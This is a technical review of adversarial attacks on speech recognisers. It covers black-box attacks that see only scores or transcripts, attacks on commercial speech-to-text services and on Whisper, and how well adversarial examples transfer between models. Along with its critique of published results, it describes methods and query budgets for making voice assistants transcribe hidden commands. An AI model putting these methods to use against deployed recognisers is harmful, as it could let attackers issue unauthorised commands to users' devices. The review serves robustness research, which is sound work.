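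"Grey-box" fairly describes the Berkeley attack and its score-based successors, but working without the weights is still useful. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's layers or rebuild its feature extraction. A score-based attack could therefore run on a later version of DeepSpeech without the rewriting that Carlini and Wagner's code would need, as long as the attacker still received the probabilities and knew which symbol each one belonged to.

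An attacker has little reason to accept these limits on DeepSpeech itself, since anyone can download its weights and use the faster and quieter white-box attack. The experiments are mainly useful for testing what might work on a recogniser whose weights are secret, but services of that kind rarely reveal the necessary scores. Du and colleagues didn't run their black-box search on the commercial recognisers they studied, because these returned only a final transcript. Wang, Zhang and colleagues name the same obstacle for MGSA and call for an efficient attack that needs only the output text.

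## Black-box attacks that see only the transcript

An attacker who receives only the final text usually can't tell whether a change helped. In the earlier two-frame recording, the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has 0.4 in each frame, so a greedy decoder returns an empty transcript. An attacker who wants "a" might find a change that raises its probability to 0.49 in both frames. A score-based attacker would see the CTC loss for "a" fall from 0.45 to 0.30 and know that the change helped, but the transcript stays empty. If the probability then rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the transcript becomes "a". A search guided by text therefore has to get through long stretches where the transcript stays the same before it reaches a point where the transcript changes.

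Speech recognisers sometimes return no transcript. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed the spoken commands "stop" and "backward" and submitted the result to Google's speech-to-text service, which returned nothing, whereas an image classifier given a blend of a cat and a dog still chose a label. They concluded that audio between two commands can produce no text, which leaves a search without feedback to guide it from one command to the other.

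An untargeted attacker can get around the plateaus by measuring distance. He picks a direction θ, meaning a pattern of changes across all the samples, and makes the pattern louder until the transcript changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ C(x)

If a perturbation leaves the transcript intact at a peak of 400 sample units but makes it wrong at 500, the attacker can find the threshold to within one unit using seven queries that each halve the interval. A slightly different direction usually has a slightly different threshold, so the threshold gives the attacker a number that changes smoothly with direction.

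*Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* describes a small network that learns to predict g(θ) from the thresholds already measured. The attacker can compute gradients through this network to find a promising direction, and use queries only to check it. With 5,000 queries per clip on a transformer recogniser, the perturbations peaked about 29 dB below the speech. SignOpt, an existing attack from image research, did almost exactly as well with the same number of queries. An attack counted as successful if it changed even one letter of the transcript.

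This doesn't carry over easily to targeted attacks, because very few directions will produce a chosen phrase such as "open the door" at any volume, whereas almost any direction will spoil a transcript if the perturbation is loud enough.

### Searching with two objectives

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, used a genetic algorithm that scores each candidate recording by its acoustic distance from the original and by an edit distance between transcripts. The acoustic distance is measured between the two recordings' MFCCs, which the attacker can compute without a query. The algorithm searches for a transcript far from the original one in an untargeted attack, or close to the chosen phrase in a targeted attack.

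Carlini and Wagner needed a constant to weigh loudness against success. Khare and colleagues avoided that constant by comparing candidates through Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a targeted attack. Lower is better in both columns.

| Candidate | MFCC distance from the original | Edits from the target |
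|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 3 |
| C | 16 | 6 |

Candidate A dominates candidate C because it is closer to the original and its transcript is no worse. B also dominates C. A is closer to the original than B, but B is closer to the target, so neither dominates the other. Both belong to the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

On a plateau, where many candidates have the same transcript, the MFCC distance still separates them, but it can only favour those closer to the original recording. It doesn't indicate which are closer to producing the target.

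Khare and colleagues tried two optimisers. The simpler, MOGA, ranks the candidates on each objective separately. It then pairs parents of equal rank, pairs the best on one objective with the worst on the other, or picks parents at random, favouring better candidates. NSGA-II keeps the best few candidates unchanged, sorts the rest by dominance and uses the crowding around each one to maintain variety.

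Both attacks start with 100 copies of the recording, each with random noise added. Each pair of parents produces three children, which are weighted averages of the two. Averaging makes the noise quieter. If the parents carry unrelated noise of equal power, the noise in their midpoint has half that power. Each attack then adds new noise to about 0.5% of each child's samples and passes the best 30 candidates to the next generation. It stops after 50 generations, or earlier if the Pareto front stops changing.

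The paper gives no query count. Testing 100 candidates in each of 50 generations would take 5,000 queries. Testing three children from each of 100 pairs in every generation would take about 15,000.

### Word errors that are counts

The experiment used 100 Common Voice clips to test DeepSpeech and Kaldi, the hybrid recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked. The paper labels all the figures below as word error rates.

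| Test | DeepSpeech | Kaldi |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clips | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Untargeted, MOGA | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Untargeted, NSGA-II | 3.7 | 4.68 |
| Targeted, MOGA (errors against the target) | 2.14 | 3.33 |
| Targeted, NSGA-II (errors against the target) | 1.5 | 3.33 |

The increase of up to 980% reported in the abstract comes from DeepSpeech's rise from 0.5 to 5.4. If 5.4 is a ratio, it would mean more than five errors for every word spoken, and the recogniser would have to insert a lot of extra text. The printed examples show far lower error rates. In one, "The one you are blocking" became "the money of locking", which is four errors in five words, or 80%.

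The figures make sense if they are the average number of wrong words per clip. Khare and colleagues describe the targeted results as the number of "words away" from the target. Their description also implies that a typical clip has about five words, so DeepSpeech's error rate rose from roughly 10% to a little over 100%. That is severe damage, but the 980% figure is so high largely because the error rate started low.

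The targeted results are harder to interpret. In the text, the average distance from the target is 1.0 words for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi, each lower than both of the table's targeted figures for that recogniser. Subtracting DeepSpeech's 0.5 errors on unaltered clips from 1.5 would give 1.0, but the same correction doesn't give 1.83 for Kaldi.

Khare and colleagues don't report how often the transcript matched the target exactly. One of the three targeted examples they print did, with "i've got to go to him" becoming "a cat". Another produced "all of these shapes" instead of the target "all of these". Targets could be as short as two words, and an empty transcript is only two errors away from a two-word target. An average of 1.5 errors could therefore include many attacks that got no closer to the target than an empty transcript would.

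The choice of the final candidate may also have hurt the results. If several candidates are equally good by dominance, the attack picks one at random. Unless another candidate ties with it, the one with the smallest MFCC distance is on the Pareto front however poor its transcript, so the attack could pick it over a working example.

The altered recordings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals. If the added noise is uncorrelated with the speech, that corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 to 14 dB.

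### Listeners, a second recogniser and the Berkeley rerun

Khare and colleagues asked 27 people to listen to attacked clips, and more than 80% needed little or no effort to understand them. When asked to tell originals from attacked clips, participants were right half the time, no better than guessing. But 27% of answers about whether a clip had been altered mentioned ticks in the background.

The listeners' transcripts averaged 1.5 wrong words per clip, or about 30% if the clips had five words. Khare and colleagues take this as evidence that people noticed no significant difference. They report no human transcripts of the unaltered clips, so it is unclear whether the noise caused these errors or the recordings were hard to understand anyway.

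They also tested each recogniser on the untargeted examples made for the other. Kaldi made 1.9 errors per clip on the DeepSpeech examples, compared with 1.0 on unaltered speech and about 4 to 5 when attacked directly. DeepSpeech made 3.6 errors on the Kaldi examples, almost as many as the 3.7 it made when attacked directly with NSGA-II.

DeepSpeech may just have been more sensitive to noise. The cross-test did not include a comparison with random noise of the same strength, so it doesn't show that the two recognisers share a weakness that the attack exploited.

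Khare and colleagues also ran the score-based attack by Taori and colleagues on the same clips and targets. Its transcripts were an average of 5.0 words from the target, far more than 1.5 or 2.14. The original transcripts were only about five or six words from their targets, so the attack made almost no progress in this rerun.

The likely reason is that the rerun had too few generations. Taori and colleagues allowed 3,000, after which their transcripts were 2.3 letters from two-word targets. Khare and colleagues don't state how many they allowed in the rerun. If they stopped it after 50, like their own attack, it had a sixtieth of the usual number. The rerun's correlation of 0.99 fits this explanation, because noise builds up over the generations and Taori and colleagues' finished examples averaged 0.946. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that text is a better guide than scores.

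### A perturbation that tolerates bad timing

Evolutionary search with several objectives can also optimise for properties other than quietness. In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) looked for perturbations that still work when they start too early or too late.

The attacked model was a convolutional network, much simpler than DeepSpeech, that assigns one of ten words to a one-second clip. The attack is score-based because the attacker receives the network's confidence in each word. There were no target phrases, so the perturbation only had to stop the network from choosing the right word.

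The search minimises the network's average confidence in the right word over different time lags, the standard deviation of that confidence, and the MFCC distance from the original. The standard deviation matters because an attack with a low average can still fail at a few lags. For a clip of the word "down", Ishida and Ono compared two perturbations with the same average confidence. The one with the lower standard deviation worked at every lag they tested, while the other sometimes failed when it started 0.2 to 0.4 seconds late.

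The attack ran for 2,000 generations with a population of 100 and tested each candidate at nine lags of up to half a second in either direction. If every generation produced 100 new candidates, one perturbation would take 1.8 million queries.

The perturbations worked at all lags for six of the ten words. For those six, an attacker could play the sound in a loop without waiting for the speaker, since starting 0.7 seconds late is the same as starting 0.3 seconds early in the next repetition. Perturbations from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm stopped working with even a small lag.

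Ishida and Ono show one selected perturbation per word, so six out of ten isn't a success rate over many recordings. They also give no SNR. A longer transcript would make the problem harder, because a shifted perturbation would overlap different sounds throughout the sentence.

### Starting from the target phrase

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, avoided the search for the target phrase by starting with it. Their attack, Occam, uses a text-to-speech service to synthesise the command, which the recogniser already transcribes correctly. It then changes this recording step by step until it resembles the original speech or music, while keeping the transcript fixed. For a target t, the attack minimises

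L(x′) = the distance between x′ and x, if C(x′) = t
L(x′) = ∞, otherwise

The attacker uses the transcript only to check whether a candidate recording still produces the target phrase. Among the candidates that do, the better one is closer to the original recording, and the attacker can compute that distance without the recogniser. This avoids the plateaus where changing the audio leaves the transcript the same, so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped. However, the attack must stay within the set of recordings that produce the target, which may be very small.

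Each cycle works as follows:

1. Blend the current recording with the original and use 15 queries to find how far the blend can go before the transcript changes.
2. Divide the audio samples into groups.
3. For one group, propose a small move towards the original plus some random noise, leaving all the other samples as they are.
4. Keep the result if it is closer to the original and the recogniser still returns the target. Try 30 such moves, then go to the next group.

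The random noise comes from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that makes larger changes to samples where earlier changes worked. The full method also estimates which samples should change together, but this takes too much computation for audio, so Zheng and colleagues tracked only how much each sample varies.

The attack also adapts the size of its move towards the original, multiplying it by 1.5 after a success and by 1.5^(−1/4) after a failure. One success and four failures cancel out, so the size settles where about one attempt in five succeeds.

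Optimising one group of samples at a time is called cooperative co-evolution. Nobody knows in advance which samples depend on each other, so Occam tries four ways of forming groups and favours those that have recently made the most progress. It adjusts the number of groups in a similar way. On DeepSpeech, Occam reached an average SNR of 12.65 dB, while an attack that applied CMA-ES to all the samples together reached 0.85 dB with the same number of queries. Grouping and its adaptive rules therefore cut the noise power by a factor of about 15.

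### Occam on commercial services

Zheng and colleagues attacked five commercial speech-to-text services with ten commands, such as "call my wife" and "turn on the airplane mode". Every attack succeeded, but this means less than Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate. Their attack, Occam, starts from a recording that the service already transcribes as the target command and never accepts one that it doesn't, so the noise level is the better measure of how well it did. Five simpler attacks that started the same way also scored 100%, with average SNRs between 6 and 9 dB.

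| Service | Queries, targeted | SNR, targeted | SNR, untargeted after 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10,000 | 15.3 dB | 31.4 dB |
| Microsoft | 30,000 | 10.7 dB | 28.7 dB |
| Alibaba | 30,000 | 17.8 dB | 29.6 dB |
| Tencent | 30,000 | 16.7 dB | 31.7 dB |
| iFlytek | 30,000 | 11.2 dB | 40.5 dB |

The average SNR for targeted attacks was 14.4 dB, so the noise had nearly 4% of the recording's power. In a larger test of 60 commands on Alibaba's service, the SNR ranged from 9 dB for "turn off the window" to 38 dB for "what time is it", so one command's SNR is a poor guide to another's.

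*ALIF* (2024) calls Occam the first successful attack on commercial speech recognition that needs no confidence scores, but describes its cost as high. To attack voice assistants that the attacker can't query at all, Zheng and colleagues made examples on Kaldi, and 52% of them worked when played from 15 centimetres away.

When an attack starts from a spoken command, the leftover noise contains traces of that command, which a listener might understand. Zheng and colleagues played 37 volunteers examples made from songs, using 200,000 queries for each example. On average across the five services, the volunteers reported hearing someone talk in 27% of answers. They recognised more than half of the command in 9% of cases after hearing the clip once, and in 15% after hearing it twice.

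A second study, with 30 people, measured how this depends on the SNR.

| SNR | Heard talking | Recognised the command after one listening |
|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 26% | 3% |
| 12 dB | 59% | 14% |
| 8 dB | 85% | 31% |
| 6 dB | 95% | 44% |

By contrast, nobody identified the hidden phrase in Yakura and Sakuma's playback examples, even though some of the perturbations were much stronger. Yakura and Sakuma started from the music and added only what was necessary to make DeepSpeech transcribe the phrase, so the perturbation didn't have to sound like speech.

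### An untargeted attack on Whisper

An attacker can also get more out of a transcript by measuring how far its meaning has moved from the original. *Decoding Deception*, from September 2025, describes an untargeted attack that converts the original and new transcripts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and uses the similarity between the two as the score. The paper presents this as a black-box attack without transfer, since it needs neither the victim model's weights nor a substitute model.

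The attack estimates slopes by comparing the scores of two slightly different recordings, much as Taori and colleagues did with the CTC loss. Embeddings give finer feedback once the words change, but if both queries return the same text, the estimated slope is zero. The published pseudocode changes one randomly chosen audio sample at a time, which would rarely alter a word. The listed settings include 15 to 35 random directions, so the actual program may change many samples together.

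The attack counted as successful once the word error rate reached 50%, and it succeeded every time. The SNR was only 1.5 to 4 dB, so the noise had 40% to 71% of the speech's power. In one example at 4 dB, "He knows them both" became "He lives in the gulf". The paper doesn't report how many queries the attack used or how many clips were in this test. It also doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, which might cause many errors by itself.

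All the printed black-box examples come from Whisper, but the model size is not stated. DeepSpeech appears only in the white-box tests, where a single gradient step with ε = 0.06 raised its character error rate from 4.5% to 51.4%. One table lists the SNR for this test as 21.6 dB and another lists 6.0 dB. The lower figure is probably right, because ε = 0.001 gave 41.6 dB and a perturbation sixty times larger should lower the SNR by 35.6 dB.

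### What losing the scores costs

Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing Occam against two score-based attacks on DeepSpeech. They tried ten examples per dataset with each attack, using 200,000 queries for speech and 100,000 for songs.

| Attack | What the attacker receives | Exact matches: songs / LibriSpeech / Common Voice | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Scores | 1 / 1 / 1 | 18.7 dB |
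| SGEA | Scores | 4 / 7 / 8 | 18.5 dB |
| Occam | Text only | 10 / 10 / 10 | 12.7 dB |

Without scores, the noise was about 5.8 dB stronger than with SGEA, or nearly four times the power. This difference may be slightly misleading, since the score-based attacks succeeded on fewer clips, which may have been easier. At an SNR of 12.7 dB, more than half of listeners might hear someone talking, if the SNR study on commercial services also applies to DeepSpeech.

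SGEA's 63% success rate is well below the 98% in its original study, although several of the same researchers ran both studies. The commands here were longer than many of the earlier targets, and the query budget was smaller than the 300,000 that Zheng and colleagues list for SGEA.

The number of queries depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Against the commercial services, Occam needed only 200 queries to make a transcript wrong, at an SNR of about 29 dB or more. Getting the services to transcribe a chosen command took 10,000 to 30,000 queries and much stronger noise. At one query a second, 30,000 queries take a little over eight hours. Score-based attacks on DeepSpeech needed query budgets of the same order, so losing access to scores affects the noise more clearly than the query count.

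Guo and colleagues report targeted attacks on commercial services that take about 1,500 queries, or 25 minutes. They add short speech sounds while the victim is speaking a command, and their example commands are single words like "open" and "down". They report using 65.5% fewer queries than their baseline, which implies that the baseline used about 4,350, far fewer than Zheng and colleagues used for their main results.

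Target length may be the tightest limit on these attacks. The longest commands Zheng and colleagues tested have five words. Occam has to start from audio that contains the whole command as recognisable speech, so a clip can't hold much more text than a person could say in the same time. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack could fit in more than three times as much.

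## Whether an attack on one recogniser works on another

Sending thousands of recordings to a commercial service takes hours and may alert its operator. An attacker could avoid this by building the adversarial example on a recogniser he owns (the substitute), where he can compute gradients as in any white-box attack. He then submits the finished file to the recogniser he wants to fool (the victim). He doesn't need the victim's weights or scores. The attack transfers if the victim has the same weakness as the substitute.

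An attack on one image classifier often works on another, but Carlini and Wagner left open whether this is true of speech recognisers. The answer depends on whether the attack is targeted. Untargeted transfer only requires the second recogniser to make mistakes, which can differ from the first's, while targeted transfer requires it to output the phrase the attacker chose. The Google Voice clips, the WaveNet test and the exchange of examples between DeepSpeech and Kaldi were all untargeted.

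### Nearly identical networks

In *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues report the most discouraging result for targeted attacks. Even when they trained recognisers with the same architecture, settings, data and random seed, examples made on one were unlikely to work on another. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) describes these recognisers as LSTM networks of the DeepSpeech 2 type and gives the targeted success rate as 0%.

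The survey attributes the failure to the graphics cards used for training. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences can grow during training until the networks respond differently to the same perturbation. Even an attacker who knew everything about the victim's training would still have to predict this randomness.

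Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found only limited transfer between two different designs, DeepSpeech and a transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence.

CommanderSong, an earlier attack that hides commands in songs, produced examples on Kaldi that also worked on the Chinese service iFlytek but not on DeepSpeech. *SoK* suggests that iFlytek may have been using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, meaning one trained further on new data. Fine-tuning may leave much of a network's behaviour unchanged, so an example made on the original model could still work on the fine-tuned one.

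*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers a different explanation. CommanderSong's designers added random noise during the optimisation, which made their examples less sensitive to small changes. The failed DeepSpeech examples may have fitted one network too closely. On this view, whether an example transfers can depend more on how robust it is than on how similar the two models are.

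### Six factors tested one at a time

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) changed parts of a recogniser one by one to find out what prevents targeted transfer (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They could not measure the effect of any single part, so they switched to a much simpler recogniser.

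The new network had about 250,000 weights and recognised spoken digits from one to nine in one-second clips. It computed MFCCs, passed them through a plain recurrent layer and assigned a character to each frame. Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies with identical settings and attacked only clips that all five transcribed correctly. They made 4,050 adversarial examples, each of which fooled the copy it was made against with a confidence above 0.99, and tested each example on the other four copies.

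On average, 42% of the examples produced the chosen digit on another copy, compared with the 12.5% expected from a random choice among the eight wrong digits. However, the attack did not limit the size of the perturbation, and the paper gives no noise levels. A quieter attack might have transferred less often.

Abdullah and colleagues then made one change at a time and trained five new copies for each.

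| Recogniser | Targeted transfer | Accuracy on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original digit recogniser | 42% | 95% |
| Pictures of digits instead of speech | 19% | 93% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% | 95% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent layer | 88% | 94% |
| One label per clip instead of a character per frame | 99% | not reported |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of 9 | 19% | 92% |
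| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% | 95% |

The output format made the largest difference, since a few wrong frames can spoil a word that the network spells out frame by frame.

The drop to 4% for longer sequences may occur because every digit has to transfer. If each digit transferred independently at the original rate of 42%, all four would be right in 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of cases. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. The paper attributes the drop to adding "just a single word", but the sequences grew from one digit to four.

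Chance also explains some of the vocabulary effect, because with 30 words a random wrong answer matches the target only 3% of the time. The five copies also agreed with each other less often on unaltered speech, 87% of the time instead of 92%, but Abdullah and colleagues argue that this change is too small to account for the whole drop.

The low transfer rate for pictures reflects unsuitable processing and doesn't show that pictures are harder to attack than speech. Abdullah and colleagues flattened each picture into a string of 16,384 numbers and processed it as if it were sound, including the MFCC step. This separates neighbouring pixels. When they trained an ordinary convolutional image classifier of about the same size on handwritten digits, every example transferred.

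### How much is due to recurrence

Of the six factors, only the recurrent layer is specific to recurrent networks. When Abdullah and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional layer of about the same size, the transfer rate rose from 42% to 88%. They did not establish why. The recurrent state may carry small differences between two networks forward from frame to frame. Abdullah and colleagues expect LSTM and GRU layers to reduce transfer even more because these layers have more weights, but they did not test this.

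Using MFCCs does not depend on recurrence, since Baidu's recurrent recognisers did not use them and a convolutional network can. The character-by-character output, the large vocabulary and the length of the sentences are common to recognisers that can transcribe ordinary speech.

Removing recurrence isn't enough to make targeted examples transfer. Abdullah and colleagues trained several identical copies of wav2letter, a full-sized convolutional recogniser, on LibriSpeech, and none of the targeted examples transferred. At the earlier rate of 88% per word, about 15% of 15-word sentences should have transferred. Something else about full-sized recognisers must therefore block transfer, such as their size or their much larger vocabulary.

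Abdullah and colleagues concluded that recognisers in everyday use would probably remain resistant to targeted examples that existing gradient attacks had produced on other recognisers. Later the same year, Abdullah and two co-authors showed that an important group of newer models was vulnerable to such examples.

### Targeted transfer between self-supervised models

Newer models such as Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM learn in two stages. In the first, called self-supervised pre-training, the network trains on large amounts of speech without transcripts and learns to predict hidden parts of the recordings. In the second, it learns to transcribe from a smaller set of labelled recordings. These models process raw audio with convolutional layers and a transformer, and learn to output characters with the CTC loss. They have no MFCC step and no recurrent layers.

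Olivier and colleagues changed the Carlini and Wagner attack in several ways to help it transfer:

- They attacked Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together by adding their losses.
- They kept a fixed cap on the perturbation instead of lowering it after each success.
- They left dropout switched on, so that random parts of the substitute networks were inactive at each step.
- They ran 10,000 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss on a third model, Data2Vec Base.

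The attack used 85 LibriSpeech clips of three to seven seconds, with ordinary English sentences of similar length as targets. The targeted success rate is one minus the word error rate against the target, or zero if that would be negative. A targeted rate of 80% therefore means about a fifth of the words were wrong, and it doesn't show how many transcripts matched the target exactly. The untargeted rate is the word error rate against the original words, capped at 100%.

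The table shows some of the victims. At an SNR of 30 dB, the perturbation has 0.1% of the recording's power.

| Victim | Speech used for self-supervised training | Targeted, 30 dB | Targeted, 22 dB | Untargeted, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | LibriSpeech | 50.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
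| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 22.9% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | none | 7.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | none | 6.5% | 1.2% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | none | 5.9% | 1.5% | 86.4% |

The CRDNN, which has recurrent layers, and the SpeechBrain transformer, which has none, both resisted the targeted attack. In this test, self-supervised training rather than recurrence separated the vulnerable models from the resistant ones. The remaining rate of 6% or 7% may reflect only a few words that the transcript and the target happened to share, especially since the rate fell when the perturbation became louder.

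Untargeted attacks transferred much better. The models without self-supervised training got at least 63% of the words wrong, compared with their usual 2% to 4% on LibriSpeech. Random noise at 0.1% of the recording's power would probably not cause so many errors. Puzzlingly, the louder perturbation caused fewer errors on the two SpeechBrain models, about 76% to 77%.

To isolate the effect of pre-training, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without it. They used one substitute at a time and 1,000 steps, and measured success by the percentage of matching characters. Two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20%, so only higher rates indicate some success.

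Adversarial examples made on pre-trained models with full fine-tuning scored about 25% to 47% on other pre-trained models, but only 7% to 11% on models trained from scratch. Examples made on models trained from scratch scored only 2% to 3% on pre-trained models. They scored 19% to 23% on other models trained from scratch, about the level of unrelated sentences.

The models trained from scratch were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3% on unaltered speech, which could have distorted the comparison. Olivier and colleagues therefore added pre-trained models that had learned from only one or ten hours of transcribed speech. These were no more accurate, with error rates of 24.5% and 11.1%, but were still vulnerable to examples from other pre-trained models.

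Success depended heavily on the choice of substitute. At the word level, examples made on Wav2Vec2 Base alone scored 0% on every Data2Vec and HuBERT model. Those made on HuBERT Large alone scored between 14% and 55% on other pre-trained models that had been trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech transcripts. The high rates in the table therefore come from a strengthened attack, and an attacker who picks a poor substitute may fail completely.

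Adding a language model to the victim recognisers raised the targeted success rate by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points. The targets were normal English sentences, so the language model corrected the attack's small mistakes, though it can block an odd phrase.

### Why the phrase survives

Olivier and colleagues suggest that targeted transfer requires two networks to have learned many of the same features, meaning the patterns in sound they use to make decisions. Speech is so redundant that a person can understand it after a filter has removed most of its frequencies. One recogniser may therefore rely on low frequencies while another relies on high ones, and a perturbation that exploits the features of one may have little effect on the other.

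Self-supervised training requires a network to learn more of the structure in speech, because it has to predict hidden parts of the recording and not just the words. Two networks that learn most of this structure will have more in common, which would help a perturbation produce the same sentence on both.

The overlap needed should also depend on how precise the target is. Olivier and colleagues tested this on five small recognisers trained without self-supervision, using an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise unchanged transcript. It transferred in 18% of cases on average, whereas complete target sentences had not transferred at all in the DeepSpeech 2 experiments. In their image experiments, an attack that set only a classifier's top choice transferred more than 30% of the time, but the rate fell towards 10%, about chance level, as the attack had to set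 more of the ranking.

This fits the results on digits, where longer sequences and a larger vocabulary made transfer harder. It also helps explain why untargeted transfer is much easier. Many different disruptions can spoil a sentence, so an untargeted attack can transfer even if the networks have only some weaknesses in common.

The explanation remains a hypothesis because Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap between features. Shared training data could also contribute, since the highest rates came from victims pre-trained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the substitutes. But shared data is not a complete explanation either, because WavLM was also pre-trained on these recordings, along with other speech, and its rate was only 21.7%.

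### Adding reversed speech

An untargeted attack can work without a substitute model. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) mixed each recording with a reversed copy of itself, which they called a vocal mask. The attack needs no gradients or queries, and the attacker controls only the copy's volume.

They tested it on sentences from TIMIT, a collection of American English speech. The table gives word error rates against the original words, where 1.00 means 100%.

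| Recording | DeepSpeech | Kaldi | wav2letter | CMUSphinx | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Reversed copy at full volume | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| Reversed copy at −10 dB | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Reversed copy at −15 dB | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Reversed copy at −20 dB | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
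| Carlini and Wagner attack | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

At −15 dB, DeepSpeech's error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.35, while the human rate rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The reversed copy has the same power as the original before the reduction, so the SNR is exactly 15 dB and the noise has about 3% of the speech's power. That is about thirty times the relative noise power of the 30 dB examples that transferred between self-supervised models.

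The human figures are weak evidence. Seven people each transcribed 34 clips of a single type. There were seven types, so each human figure seems to come from one listener, and the rise from 0.07 to 0.10 may partly reflect a difference between two people. The study also didn't test ordinary background speech at the same level. DeepSpeech might have made just as many mistakes with that, in which case the reversal would have added no errors of its own.

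Tay and colleagues claim that their attack at −15 dB is more effective than Carlini and Wagner's, but their own table contradicts this for every recogniser shown here. On DeepSpeech, the error rate against the original words is 0.35 for their attack and 0.49 for Carlini and Wagner's. Even 0.49 is surprisingly low, because a successful targeted attack replaces the whole sentence and should bring the rate close to 1. Many of the examples had probably already failed on DeepSpeech, perhaps because its version or decoder differed from the one used to make them.

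The same examples increased the error rates of Kaldi, wav2letter and CMUSphinx, which looks like untargeted transfer. Without a test of random noise at the same level, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the attack's design.

### Whisper and other current recognisers

Whisper copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings, but this does not protect it from an attacker who has its weights. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj report that white-box attacks fooled Whisper models of all sizes on a large majority of inputs. They tested targeted attacks, which produced a chosen sentence, and untargeted ones, against which Whisper was no more robust than earlier recognisers. They also found that fooling the language detector was an easy way to degrade the multilingual models.

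Anyone can download Whisper, so it is also a convenient substitute. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an untargeted transfer attack that uses Whisper-small this way. A WavLM encoder turns the speech into self-supervised features. The attack changes these by up to 10% of their overall size, instead of adding noise directly to the recording. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, then rebuilds the recording. Over 50 steps, the attack lowers the probability that Whisper-small gives to the correct transcript.

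The idea resembles the 2017 experiments that altered MFCCs and rebuilt the speech, but modern vocoders produce much more natural sound. It also fits the hypothesis about shared features, because the attack changes patterns that several recognisers may use, rather than changing individual audio samples.

On Whisper-small itself, the attack raised the word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%, slightly less than some competing attacks did. When transferred to other recognisers, it produced an error rate averaging 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest competing attack did. Without defences, the rate was 52.96% on Whisper-large and lower on recognisers of other designs, at 42.12% on Wav2Vec2 and 39.80% on HuBERT.

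Signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure of how audible this attack is. The vocoder regenerates the whole waveform, and small shifts in the position of the waves can change the ratio a lot without changing what a person hears. This makes it hard to compare the attack's audibility with that of attacks that add a quiet perturbation.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different obstacle, which is that an attacker can't hear live speech in advance. Its untargeted attack transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and Llama 3, a language model, predicts how the sentence will continue. A generator network then uses the audio and the predicted text to produce three seconds of noise for the words that come next.

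At an SNR of 20 dB, this raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2.05% to 35.63%, about three times the error rate under the best previous attack on live speech. The text accounted for up to 20 percentage points. But Xie and colleagues had trained the generator using Wav2Vec2's gradients, so this result measures a white-box attack prepared in advance rather than transfer to another recogniser. Wav2Vec2 also supplied the transcript of the opening words.

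In every test that assumed no computing delay, the attack even did better than a standard gradient attack that had the whole recording. An attack with complete information should be able to find any perturbation that the generator can, so the gradient attack was probably far from its limit. The real program takes an average of 0.6 seconds to produce the noise, which is fast enough for live speech.

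The strongest recent evidence of transfer concerns fine-tuned models. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the weights secret protects these models. They computed untargeted perturbations on the public model, without querying the fine-tuned versions, and then applied the perturbations to those versions.

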